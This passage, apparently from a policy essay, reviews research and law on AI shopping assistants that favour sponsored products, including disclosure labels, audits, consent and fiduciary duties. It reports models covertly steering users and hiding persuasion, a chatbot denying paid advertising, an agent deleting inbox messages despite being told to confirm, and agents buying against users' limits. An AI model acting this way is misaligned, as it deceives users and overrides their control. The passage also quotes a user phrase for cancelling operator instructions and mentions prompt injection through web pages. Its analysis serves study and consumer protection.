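The labels and the warning together lowered the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 5.7 points. That drop could be chance, since the published standard errors imply that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The researchers also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. But even with the labels and the warning, people chose sponsored books 35 points more often than expected by chance, so most of the influence remained.

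The way the models wrote suggests a reason. In the unlabelled persuasion version, they gave sponsored books an average of 67 more words. They often hedged about the other books or described them in a flat line or two. Conversations with more hedging and flat description were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but the models decided when to write this way, so the link may not be causal. Outright false claims were rare. A "Sponsored" label marks the promoted book but not the dull descriptions of the other four, so a reader who discounts the praise still has no reason to suspect that another book deserved a better description.

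Hiding the persuasion reduced its effect from 61.2% to 40.7%, because the models toned down their writing to make it less noticeable. Hidden persuasion still worked far better than putting sponsored books first, and very few people noticed it. A company that cares about its reputation might well accept the smaller effect in exchange for the lower risk of detection.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias. In the unlabelled persuasion version, only 22.3% of participants noticed any steering, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people's difficulty was therefore in suspecting any steering at all. The labelled group's 35.1% may understate what they knew, because the survey asked about bias, and someone who had read the labels might not consider a chatbot with declared sponsors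 biased.

The participants chose cheap books in a single session. The results may not apply to choosing a laptop or a loan, where people have more reason to check. A real advertiser could also do better than random sponsorship by promoting products to the people most likely to want them.

### Keeping the book after learning the truth

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, equivalent to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it.

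Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models really convinced people, because people talked into books they didn't want would have taken the dollar. This weakens the complaint against steering, because most people who had wanted the book still wanted it after learning how the assistant had promoted it. It's therefore hard to argue that they all ended up with something worthless to them.

But the dollar test is too coarse to show whether readers got the best book for them. Suppose a reader values one novel at $6 and the sponsored novel at $3. Both are worth more than $1, so the reader keeps the sponsored novel before and after the debriefing, and the $3 loss does not appear in the data. Li reports the result only as a finding about that one measure.

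Participants also couldn't swap the book for a different one. The debriefing told them which books were sponsored, but it didn't give them the descriptions a fair assistant would have written of the other four, so they were still judging their choice against a slanted shortlist.

Someone can also be wronged without losing anything. If a doctor takes a secret payment to prescribe one of two equally good drugs, the patient's health doesn't suffer, but the patient would have good reason to object on finding out. Similarly, a reader who picked a novel because the assistant had understated the merits of the alternatives chose for a poor reason, even if they enjoy the book. Graff judges an influence by the risk it predictably creates for people's autonomy, so on this account the reader's contentment afterwards isn't enough to show that the steering was acceptable. It is better evidence of how much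 harm the steering did.

People in the labelled group apparently didn't learn from the "Sponsored" label what they later learned from the debriefing, which lowered their keep rate by the same amount as in the groups with no labels. If they had understood the warning, they should have had little left to learn. The labelled group is still a harder case, because people who read the label and chose the book anyway seem to have accepted the influence, and some of them surely did.

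### Ads woven into the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues, in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), tested a more conventional kind of disclosure. They built a chatbot that worked ads into its replies, and 179 people who didn't know about the ads used it for tasks such as planning a weekend away. For 58 of them, the replies carried a "Sponsored" button modelled on the one in Google's search results. About half of the 58 noticed the button, and no more than four clicked it.

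Without the button, some people mistook the ads for helpful references. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned two online learning companies because they were popular and trustworthy. People who used the GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads rated it more credible and helpful than the version with no ads. The button made people trust the chatbot less and made them less inclined to follow its suggestions.

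Many more people asked the chatbot about the ads, or told it to stop, than clicked the button. Asking is natural in a conversation, which suggests that an assistant should be able to explain its own sponsorship. One participant reported that the chatbot, when asked, denied that anyone was paying it to advertise, and a label does little to inform people if the assistant contradicts it.

The groups had only about 30 people each, and the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. The chatbot also put an ad in every reply where one was remotely relevant. Rarer ads would annoy people less but would probably be harder to spot.

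Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied what people notice when no label exists. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about pairs of replies, one neutral and one manipulative. One of the 11 manipulative patterns was brand favouritism, in which a model promotes particular brands without disclosing what influenced it. The definition covers both biased training data and commercial arrangements, so it includes brand preferences that nobody chose.

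Participants readily objected to replies that seemed to have a commercial agenda. They were more likely to miss tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot politeness, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgement. A few accepted or even preferred manipulative replies that they found convenient or comforting. The study probably overstates how often shoppers would notice favouritism on their own, because every participant had a neutral reply to compare with the manipulative one and shoppers do not.

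People say they want to be told about ads, but that doesn't mean a warning will work. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which the most common worry was about trust and objectivity, including ads that users might never notice.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less and think it less objective. But those who saw this warning were still about as convinced that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no banner.

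This experiment was about flattery, which may be harder to resist than a sales pitch because it concerns how people see themselves. But as in the e-book experiment, the warning changed what people noticed more than what they did. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such warnings give a false sense of protection. Evidence on ads is still sparse. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares labeled and unlabeled ads in different positions, notes that there is little systematic work on disclosure in AI answers.

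### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person got advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

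Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. The people they advised discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their estimates averaged about $17 without disclosure and $18 with it, so disclosure increased the adviser's influence on them.

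Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also make advisers feel morally licensed to exaggerate, because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports the effect again.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led many to do so. Disclosure therefore does the most good when advisers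 can choose whether to take the money.

It isn't obvious how much of this applies to AI. Shoppers are unlikely to worry about offending a chatbot, and they usually decide in private. Salvi and colleagues found that the labels barely changed how the models wrote, with no sign of extra exaggeration. The one notable difference was that models sometimes used the label to promote a book, presenting its sponsorship as a mark of quality.

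The motive to compensate could still affect the company. If labels reduced sales and the company kept whichever version of the assistant sold the most, the assistant might become pushier even if nobody decided to exaggerate. Managers may also feel that a label entitles them to push harder. The 2014 experiments suggest a more hopeful possibility, which is that a company that has to label paid recommendations may decide they aren't worth selling.

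### American rules on deceptive rankings

American law on paid rankings mainly forbids misleading people about the payment. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. In 2020 it alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, advertised its rankings as objective while selling companies higher positions. LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle.

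In 2013 the commission's staff also wrote to search engine companies, urging them to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones. Anticipating searches by voice, the staff advised companies to disclose paid results aloud. The same principle easily extends to an assistant that recommends the "best" flight because an airline pays commission.

Legal requirements are much weaker for the other kinds of disclosure. No general federal rule requires a company to explain how it ranks products, list what it left out or state its moral commitments. A developer whose system favors jackets that meet animal welfare standards could get into trouble for claiming to rank them only on price and warmth, but probably not for saying nothing about how it ranks them.

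### European rules on payment and ranking

European consumer law goes further. A 2019 amendment to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from showing consumers online search results that include paid ads, or products ranked higher because of payment, without clearly disclosing this. The ban covers search engines as well as shops. It is less certain whether a paragraph written by ChatGPT counts as "search results", although the case for including it is stronger now that regulators treat ChatGPT as a search engine.

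Online marketplaces also have to disclose the main parameters behind their rankings and the relative importance of each. Search engines have a similar duty under a separate 2019 regulation on fairness towards businesses, and must make their description public. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of that regulation because newer laws overlap with it. Even where such duties apply, a general list of parameters wouldn't tell a shopper why the down jacket is missing.

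The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on large online services, now adds other duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people there use ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties.

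The designation doesn't make the whole Act apply. Several articles in the Council of the European Union's text of the law name only "online platforms", a separate category that includes marketplaces and social networks.

| Article | Duty | Does it name very large search engines? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Don't deceive or manipulate users through the design of the interface | No |
| 26 | Label each ad and identify who paid for it | No |
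| 27 | Explain the main parameters of recommendations | No |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Yes |
| 38 | Offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling | Unclear |
| 39 | Publish a searchable archive of ads | Yes |
| 40 | Give regulators and researchers access to data | Yes |

Article 38's scope is unclear because the Council's text names only platforms, while a European Parliament summary includes search engines. Articles 26 and 27, which would require the most useful information for a shopper at the moment of choosing, don't apply to ChatGPT because of this designation. The articles that do apply mostly serve regulators and researchers. OpenAI already labels its ads, and consumer law covers paid results, so the gap matters more for explaining recommendations than for identifying ads.

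The duty to assess risks could apply to more of shopping than it first appears. It covers harm to fundamental rights, and the Act lists a high level of consumer protection as one of them. Companies must also consider how they select ads and design their algorithms. But the risks have to be systemic, so a tendency to favour advertisers across millions of answers might qualify, while one bad jacket recommendation wouldn't.

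It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if the designation covers only the search function, OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system". This matters for shopping because ChatGPT can recommend brands from what it learned in training, without searching the web.

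### What audits can find

A label identifies a payment but doesn't show what the payment changed. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference the payment makes:

influence = P(product recommended | payment) − P(product recommended | no payment)

Suppose the wool jacket appears in 60 of 100 shortlists when its maker pays a commission and in 25 of 100 when nobody pays. The commission then raises the jacket's rate of appearance by 35 percentage points. A "Sponsored" label would appear on the jacket in all 60 lists, although the jacket would have been in about 25 of them anyway. To measure the effect of the commission, somebody has to run the same requests without it.

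Large effects are easy to detect by comparing answers given with and without the payment. About 30 of each would usually be enough to detect a jump from 25% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% would take about 1,250 of each, which is feasible for an auditor but not for a shopper.

The comparison also works when there is nothing to label. Qiu and Mei give the example of an answer about tiredness that suggests a vitamin deficiency before lifestyle changes because supplement makers have paid for that emphasis. The answer might not name any products, so there would be no obvious place for a "Sponsored" label. An auditor could compare it with answers produced without the payment and count how often each mentions sleep or exercise. The count can also reveal omissions if the auditor has first listed what a good answer should include.

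An audit can find influences that the developer hasn't noticed and so can't disclose. Repeated tests can measure a bias toward wool jackets, for example, without establishing whether it came from money, principle or training.

Finding the cause usually requires inside access. In the e-book experiment, the model's instructions included an order to promote sponsored books. Most participants never suspected anything, but an auditor who could read the instructions would have found the order immediately. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest independent audits of such instructions. They also suggest limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use and separating recommendations from commercial goals.

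Auditors without inside access rarely have a payment-free version of the assistant to compare with, and their tests through an API may not match what users see. Results can be hard to repeat. Maier and colleagues found that a published description of an experiment wasn't enough to reproduce its rates, partly because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. An audit also goes out of date when the developer updates the model.

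The Digital Services Act should make some of this easier. Approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch is already using the law to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. The yearly audits that OpenAI has to pay for check only whether the company meets its legal duties, so it could pass while its assistant still gives shoppers a slanted list.

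The ad archive may be the most useful part for shopping. It has to show who paid for each ad, when the ad ran, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached. A researcher could use the dates to check whether ChatGPT recommends a brand more often after the brand starts advertising. The archive would help less with payments that influence an answer without producing an ad, because OpenAI would first have to recognise them as advertising and record them.

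## Consent to being curated for, and the power to change the selection

Audits can show how an assistant selects products, but not whether the shopper agreed to that method. Agreement matters because it would answer the objection that the developer is replacing the shopper's values with its own. A shopper who knowingly asks for jackets that meet the developer's animal welfare standard has adopted that standard for that purchase.

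### What a valid agreement needs

To give consent, shoppers need to understand that the assistant leaves products out, roughly why it does so, and who earns money from the result. They don't need to know how a language model works. Even then, understanding may not protect them from being influenced. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that users can always resist physical robots that smile or hesitate as people do, even when they know that no feeling lies behind these signals. People respond less strongly to characters on a screen, so the argument applies only partly to shopping assistants. But in the e-book experiment, labels and a warning also left most of the influence intact.

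Shoppers need a real option to refuse curation. A shopper who can easily switch to another assistant, or to a plain list sorted by price, loses little by refusing. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, warn that switching will become harder as agents learn about their users over the years, because a new agent would start without that information. A shopper might then put up with a ranking they dislike to keep an assistant that remembers their shoe size and allergies.

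The agreement also needs a defined scope. Someone who lets an assistant hide jackets over $150 hasn't agreed to let it favour wool jackets for a commission, or apply the same limit when they buy a car seat next month.

Finally, the shopper must be able to withdraw consent. If the assistant only gives advice, they can ask again without the restriction. An agent that acts may be harder to stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Once an agent has bought a jacket that the shop won't take back, withdrawing consent only affects later purchases.

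### From terms of service to "leave out leather"

Accepting terms of service is weak evidence of consent to curation. Few people read the terms, and a shopper wouldn't learn from a general clause about "personalised results" that down jackets were missing from the results. The company can also change its terms or practices later. A shopper who relied on OpenAI's October statement that partnerships don't influence ChatGPT's product results had no reason to check in December whether the statement was still there.

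Continued use is also weak evidence of consent. If a developer secretly excluded down jackets and a million people kept using its assistant, this would show that they liked the jackets they saw, but not that they accepted an exclusion they had never heard of. Continued use is stronger evidence after a clear notice, such as "We now list higher-welfare jackets first. You can turn this off here."

Choosing a product for its declared values comes closer to consent. The customers of an ethical travel company know roughly what it will leave out and could have booked elsewhere. But their consent may not cover every exclusion. A customer may support a company that favours experiences good for people, animals and places, and still be surprised to find no camel rides. The choice also covers only the person who made it, so an employee who has to book through the same company for work hasn't endorsed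 its values.

An explicit instruction such as "leave out leather" is the strongest of the four. The user knows what they are excluding and can reverse the instruction with another sentence. It still leaves questions open, such as whether it covers a canvas shoe with a leather label and whether the assistant should remember it next year. It is weaker if the user gave it in response to a slanted question.

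AI agents follow some instructions much better than others. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had sixteen models buy clothes for a shopper with a known history and price limit. When the item cost 20% more than the limit, the models bought it 0.4% of the time. But when the instructions described the item as a poor match for the shopper's taste, they still bought it 89% of the time, partly because the prompt had told them to complete the purchase. A user who wants to keep something out of the basket is therefore better off stating a firm limit, because the agent may treat a described preference as optional.

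### Agreeing not to see something

People can usually examine what they consent to. A patient can ask what a surgeon plans to do, but a shopper who asks for a shortlist of three jackets can't examine all the jackets left out without doing the work they wanted to avoid. Checking a few of them doesn't help much. If an assistant rejected 200 jackets, one of them wrongly, a shopper who looked at ten of the rejects at random would have a 5% chance of finding the mistake.

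People also let editors and doctors choose for them without seeing everything that was ruled out, but safeguards make that reasonable. Newspaper readers all get the same front page, and rival papers can print what it left out. A doctor is expected to discuss the main alternatives, and still has a duty to take care after the patient signs a consent form. Most AI shopping assistants offer few such safeguards.

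Another reply is that consent to a method can stand in for consent to each result, which is sometimes true. Volunteers in a blinded drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Their consent can still be valid because they know how the pills are assigned, other people oversee the trial, and they can leave.

For a shopper to consent to a selection method, the method has to be specific enough for them to predict what it will hide. "Drop anything over $150" is specific enough, unlike "show me what's best". Someone also has to check that the assistant follows the method, and the shopper's consent should lapse if an update substantially changes the method.

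An assistant can tell the user how it filtered the results without showing all of them. For example, it could write, "I left out eleven jackets that contain down. Do you want to see them?" The user can then judge the rule in a few seconds and remove it if they disagree. But an assistant can't report a bias from training that nobody has discovered, such as a preference for the top row of a page, so users can't meaningfully consent to it.

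### Asking for a comparison table

Users can sometimes undo a slanted selection by asking for something else. In May 2026, Maier and colleagues tested this with the flight experiment, in which a booking assistant had instructions to favour certain airlines. They added one of four short requests to the user's message, each no longer than thirty tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the share of trials in which the models still recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

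| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

When users asked for a comparison table, only one of the twelve models still recommended the sponsored flight more than 1% of the time, at 8%. The request also worked better than an operator's instruction to serve only the customer. That instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the request lowered it to zero.

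The table may not account for most of the effect, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well by itself. Maier and colleagues didn't test the table without the instruction. The results may mainly show that models stop favouring a sponsor when the user states a clear priority. That is encouraging for people who know what they want, but someone who cares about comfort as well as price can't reduce their wishes to one rule so easily.

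The models were also given both flights. If an assistant never retrieves the cheap flight, even a neutral and accurate table of the remaining ones will omit the best option.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. They didn't test the table with payday loans, but without it the models promoted payday lenders in nearly every trial, and the researchers argue that a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around. A table listing three lenders and their fees could also omit what the user may need to hear, which is that none of the loans is a good idea. A user who asks to compare loans hasn't asked for that advice.

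### Setting the weights directly

Users could have more lasting control if they set the weights in a ranking themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried this with people's own feeds on the social network X. They used 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement and tradition. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Each value also had a weight w between −1 and 1, and a post's score was

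score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is the post's rating for that value. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement −0.5, a post rated 6 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 5. The system then sorts the feed by score.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers ranked each person's feed by one of their top values at a time and showed it beside X's usual feed without saying which was which. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and recognised the resulting feed 63.4% of the time. The rate was 72.6% for those who moved one slider and 61.5% for those who moved several.

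People can therefore change a ranking in ways they notice, but the effect becomes harder to recognise once they balance several values. The experiments also didn't test whether these changes made people better off. Weights for shopping might be easier to use, because most people have a clearer idea of "cheaper" than of "more openness to change".

The sliders could only reorder posts that X's algorithm had already picked for the user, about 210 at a time. Similarly, a shopper with sliders for price and warmth could move the down jacket to the top of the list only if the assistant had already found it. Shoppers who can change the ranking also need some control over which products the assistant considers.

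### Who knows what to ask

If shoppers must add the right sentence to their request to be protected, the protection helps people who suspect a problem and know how to fix it. They are likely to be experienced users, and many will already compare prices carefully. Someone who trusts the assistant has no reason to add the sentence.

The informed users don't protect the others much either. Suppose 100 people ask for a flight and ten of them request a table. At the rates for the open models, the number of sponsored recommendations falls from about 47 to 42. The operator keeps nearly all its extra commission, so it has little reason to change.

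Maier and colleagues want schools to teach the technique, which would cost much less than retraining every commercial assistant. They also expect price-comparison services to expand, as they did for airfares. Both would help, but operators can change their instructions faster than schools can update their lessons. The developer could also have the assistant produce the table by default whenever it has a commercial interest in the answer. Users who found tables tedious could turn them off, and those unaware of the problem would have the same protection as everyone else.

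### Approving one purchase

When an agent proposes a single product, the user gives up both searching for products and choosing the best one. A shopper asked to approve a jacket, for example, considers only whether it is worth its price.

Requiring the shopper's approval protects them from a purchase that is worse than buying nothing, but they may still approve one that is much worse than the alternatives. In the earlier example of three phones, the shopper using the assistant would gain $210 from phone A, $190 from phone B and $50 from phone C. They would approve any of the three, because each is worth more than it costs. An agent that favoured C could therefore leave the shopper $160 worse off than if they had bought A.

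Delegation still has an advantage if the agent is honest. In the model by Guo and colleagues, the agent picks A, so the shopper doesn't mistakenly buy B from an accurate shortlist.

But sellers can respond by changing their prices. Shoppers who compare phones themselves pay too much attention to the price difference, which pushes A's maker to keep its price low. The agent gives quality its full weight, so A's maker may be able to charge more. If A's price rises to $305, the agent is still right to pick it, but the shopper gains only $195, less than the $200 they would have gained without AI. In some versions of the model, shoppers as a group end up worse off with the agent than with no AI. This result is theoretical and assumes that shoppers judge the proposed product without bias.

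People aren't always careful when they approve an agent's actions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance for spending, messages, deletion and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

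People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 54% for those with AI screening and only 40% for those with standing rules. The people with standing rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw, including the lounge pass, which 19 of 31 people accepted.

Yan assigned some of the third group's members separately, after the main recruitment, so the groups may have differed from the start. All three groups reported similar levels of control, which is a reason not to treat a feeling of control as proof of consent. A person may approve a lounge pass because they want it, or because the assistant offered it and saying yes is easy.

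Shimizu and colleagues studied when an agent should buy without asking the shopper. Fifteen people acted as shoppers and judged how far an agent could go in various situations. Even when the item suited the shopper, could be returned and had a normal price, participants did not allow an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements, usually because they wanted the agent to confirm first. The models were less cautious. In 60% of the cases where they bought despite weak evidence about the product, they had themselves marked that evidence as missing or conflicting.

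People also differed on which automatic purchases they would allow, so one setting won't suit everyone. Given 30 to 40 of a person's own judgements, a simple statistical model could typically predict whether they would allow an automatic purchase about 79% of the time. When a person hadn't allowed a purchase, the AI models still made one in 39% to 87% of cases. Giving the models a short list of that person's rules reduced this to between 11% and 48%. The researchers had derived the rules from the same cases, so the result shows that the models respect a person's wishes more often when given a personal policy, but not how well the policy would work on new purchases.

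Together, these results are a reason not to delegate the choice of product when users haven't settled their priorities or a mistake would be hard to undo. A person buying their first winter jacket may discover what matters to them by comparing a few. Reordering the same printer paper for under $30 is much less risky, because the user has already chosen the product and a mistake costs little.

### Agents that answer to the user

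Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates" that act only for the user. They distinguish representatives, who act for one side as a lawyer does, from go-betweens, who deal with both. A retail platform that advises buyers while earning commission from sellers is a go-between, and they expect most agents to work this way unless somebody intervenes. Agent advocates could run on the user's own device or in encrypted private storage online, which would limit what a platform could learn about the user.

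*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system could recommend news and social media posts. It would keep a description of the user's preferences in ordinary language, which the user could read and correct. It would record what it had shown them, gather new candidates from across the web and rank these against the description. The user could ask why an item had appeared and override the choice. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) describes similar systems, called "Attention Guardians", which would learn people's values by talking with them instead of tracking their clicks.

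A shopping agent built like this might keep a note that read, "Price and warmth count equally. No leather. No view on down." Such a note would come much closer to valid consent than terms of service do, because the user could understand it, see what it covers and withdraw any line by deleting it. If they could take the note to a different agent, they would also have a real alternative. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) similarly proposes that users set the objectives and constraints, and that the agent apply them when deciding which options to consider or exclude.

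Keeping such a note accurate takes effort, and many people prefer a service that requires none. Lazar and colleagues admit that they have no easy solution. They also acknowledge that hidden instructions in a web page could hijack the agent, which would be especially dangerous if the agent held a detailed description of its user. The agent's explanation for a recommendation may also not match how it chose that recommendation. Lazar and colleagues consider none of these problems obviously fatal, but say that only building and testing complete systems can show whether they are.

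There are commercial obstacles too. A retailer can block outside agents from its site, and capable models are expensive to train. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for common technical standards, public access to computing power and to models that platforms don't own, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

Loyalty to the user also wouldn't remove the underlying model's biases. An advocate running on GPT-4.1 might follow the user's note faithfully and still favour products in the first column of a page. It would help if the user could keep the note and change the model, so they could run the same request on models from two developers and see whether the down jacket appears on only one list.

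## Which standard of conduct should bind the curator

A shopper can leave an agent a note such as "price and warmth count equally, no leather", but only a standard of conduct that a court or regulator can enforce would oblige the company behind the agent to respect it. Four standards have serious defenders. A curator could be required to treat all sellers alike, to put the user's interests first, or to guide people towards what is good for them. Or it could be free to follow any values it likes, provided it declares them and users can easily leave.

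### Neutral display

Airline reservation systems raised this problem decades before AI assistants did. In 1976 American Airlines began installing terminals for its reservation system, SABRE, in travel agencies, and United did the same with its system, Apollo. A travel agent typed in a route and a date and got a ranked list of flights on several airlines, but the airline that owned the system put its own flights near the top. Agents made most bookings from the first screen, so a rival could lose passengers who never heard about its better flight on the second. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that giving its flights preference was the competitive reason for creating the system.

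The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, adopted rules for these systems in 1984, and a federal appeals court upheld them the following year (Federal Register, 2004). According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, the government acted after learning that the systems' owners were biasing the displays in their own favour. The rules required unbiased displays, so a system could no longer rank flights by which airline operated them. They also required airlines that owned a system to take part in their rivals' systems.

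A neutrality rule has the great advantage that an inspector can test it without knowing what any passenger wants. The inspector swaps the names of two airlines, keeps the flights the same and checks whether the order of the listings changes. The same test would work on a system that ranks jackets for shoppers.

But a display can apply the same criterion to every airline and still favour its owner. Ranking by journey time helps the airline with the most nonstop flights, and ranking by fare helps the cheapest one, so an owner can choose the criterion that favours its own flights. Thirteen years later, when the Department of Transportation added rules on fair displays, it noted in the Federal Register (1997) that it could pursue other abuses in editing and ranking under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices.

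Defenders of neutrality can reply that the rule removes the crudest abuse, and that publishing the criteria would expose most of the others. This is a good reply for flights, which most passengers judge by price and time. It is weaker for a request like "a warm jacket that isn't too expensive", because the assistant has to weigh warmth against price, and treating all jacket makers alike doesn't determine how it should do so.

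The United States ended most of its neutrality rules for airline reservation systems in January 2004 and the ban on biased displays on 31 July, according to the final rule in the Federal Register. Route Fifty's *Transportation to lift rules on airline reservation systems* (2004) reported that by then no American airline owned a reservation system and people could buy tickets from many sources. The US Justice Department had advised that the authorities should closely scrutinise any attempt by airlines to get back into the business.

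American federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, now allow a flight display system to favour certain airlines if it states at the top of each page of results that the flights don't appear in neutral order. This duty to disclose bias replaced a duty to be neutral, and the evidence on sponsorship labels gives reason to doubt that it protects passengers as well as the old duty did.

The reasons for the repeal don't easily apply to shopping assistants. Amazon sells goods and runs an assistant that recommends them, much as American Airlines once sold flights and ran SABRE. Shoppers can buy jackets in many places, but someone who relies on one assistant sees only the jackets it shows.

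The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes a form of neutrality on gatekeepers, the very large platforms designated by the European Commission. It bars them from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. The Act's definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and applies even when a service presents only one result. The ban followed a long dispute over Google, which the Commission fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price-comparison service above its rivals'. The EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024.

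This ban fits the wool commission poorly because, if an independent company makes the wool jacket, the assistant is favouring a paying customer's product, not its owner's. The Act also requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions, which might cover such a payment, but only if the assistant's owner is a gatekeeper and the European Commission has designated the service.

### Loyalty to the user

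The law requires fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, to put another person's interests ahead of their own. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that many online companies should count as "information fiduciaries". He compared their users to a doctor's patients, who reveal a great deal, can't check the doctor's work and have to trust the doctor not to use the information against them. He accepted that an online company's duties would be narrower than a doctor's, since users expect it to make money.

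Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to handle data or design technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because the duty covers design, it is useful against biased curation. A developer could obey a rule about ranking but shift the bias into the system's clarifying questions, as in Li's headphone experiment. A duty of loyalty would cover the questions, the search, the ranking and the wording of the answer.

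A loyal assistant would list the down jacket and then the synthetic one, because that list follows from the user's priorities. "Best interests" is a risky phrase, since a developer could claim to know the user's interests better than the user does. For ordinary purchases, it is safer to define loyalty as serving the user's stated priorities and asking when they are unclear.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of an American company already owe duties to its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that a company that earns its money from advertising can't also be loyal to the users whose attention and data it sells. They add that calling such companies fiduciaries could make them look trustworthy and distract from their market power.

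Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, shareholders couldn't demand that the company break it, just as they can't demand that it ignore pollution rules. That answers the legal part of the objection, but a company that earns more by favouring wool would still have a reason to do no more for its users than the courts require.

Trust law addresses that motive by generally requiring a trustee who makes a secret profit from the role to hand it over, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Suppose the maker of the wool jacket secretly pays the assistant's developer $12 for each sale. Under a similar rule, the developer would owe the shopper $12, and the shopper wouldn't have to prove that a better jacket existed. That would help a great deal, because shoppers rarely find out what an assistant left out. The rule wouldn't address bias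 that came from training, because that bias produces no payment to recover.

Khan and Pozen's worry about market power is harder to answer, but it is a reason to have competition law as well as a duty of loyalty. A loyal assistant could still charge too much, or become so dominant that nobody could tell whether a rival would have served them better.

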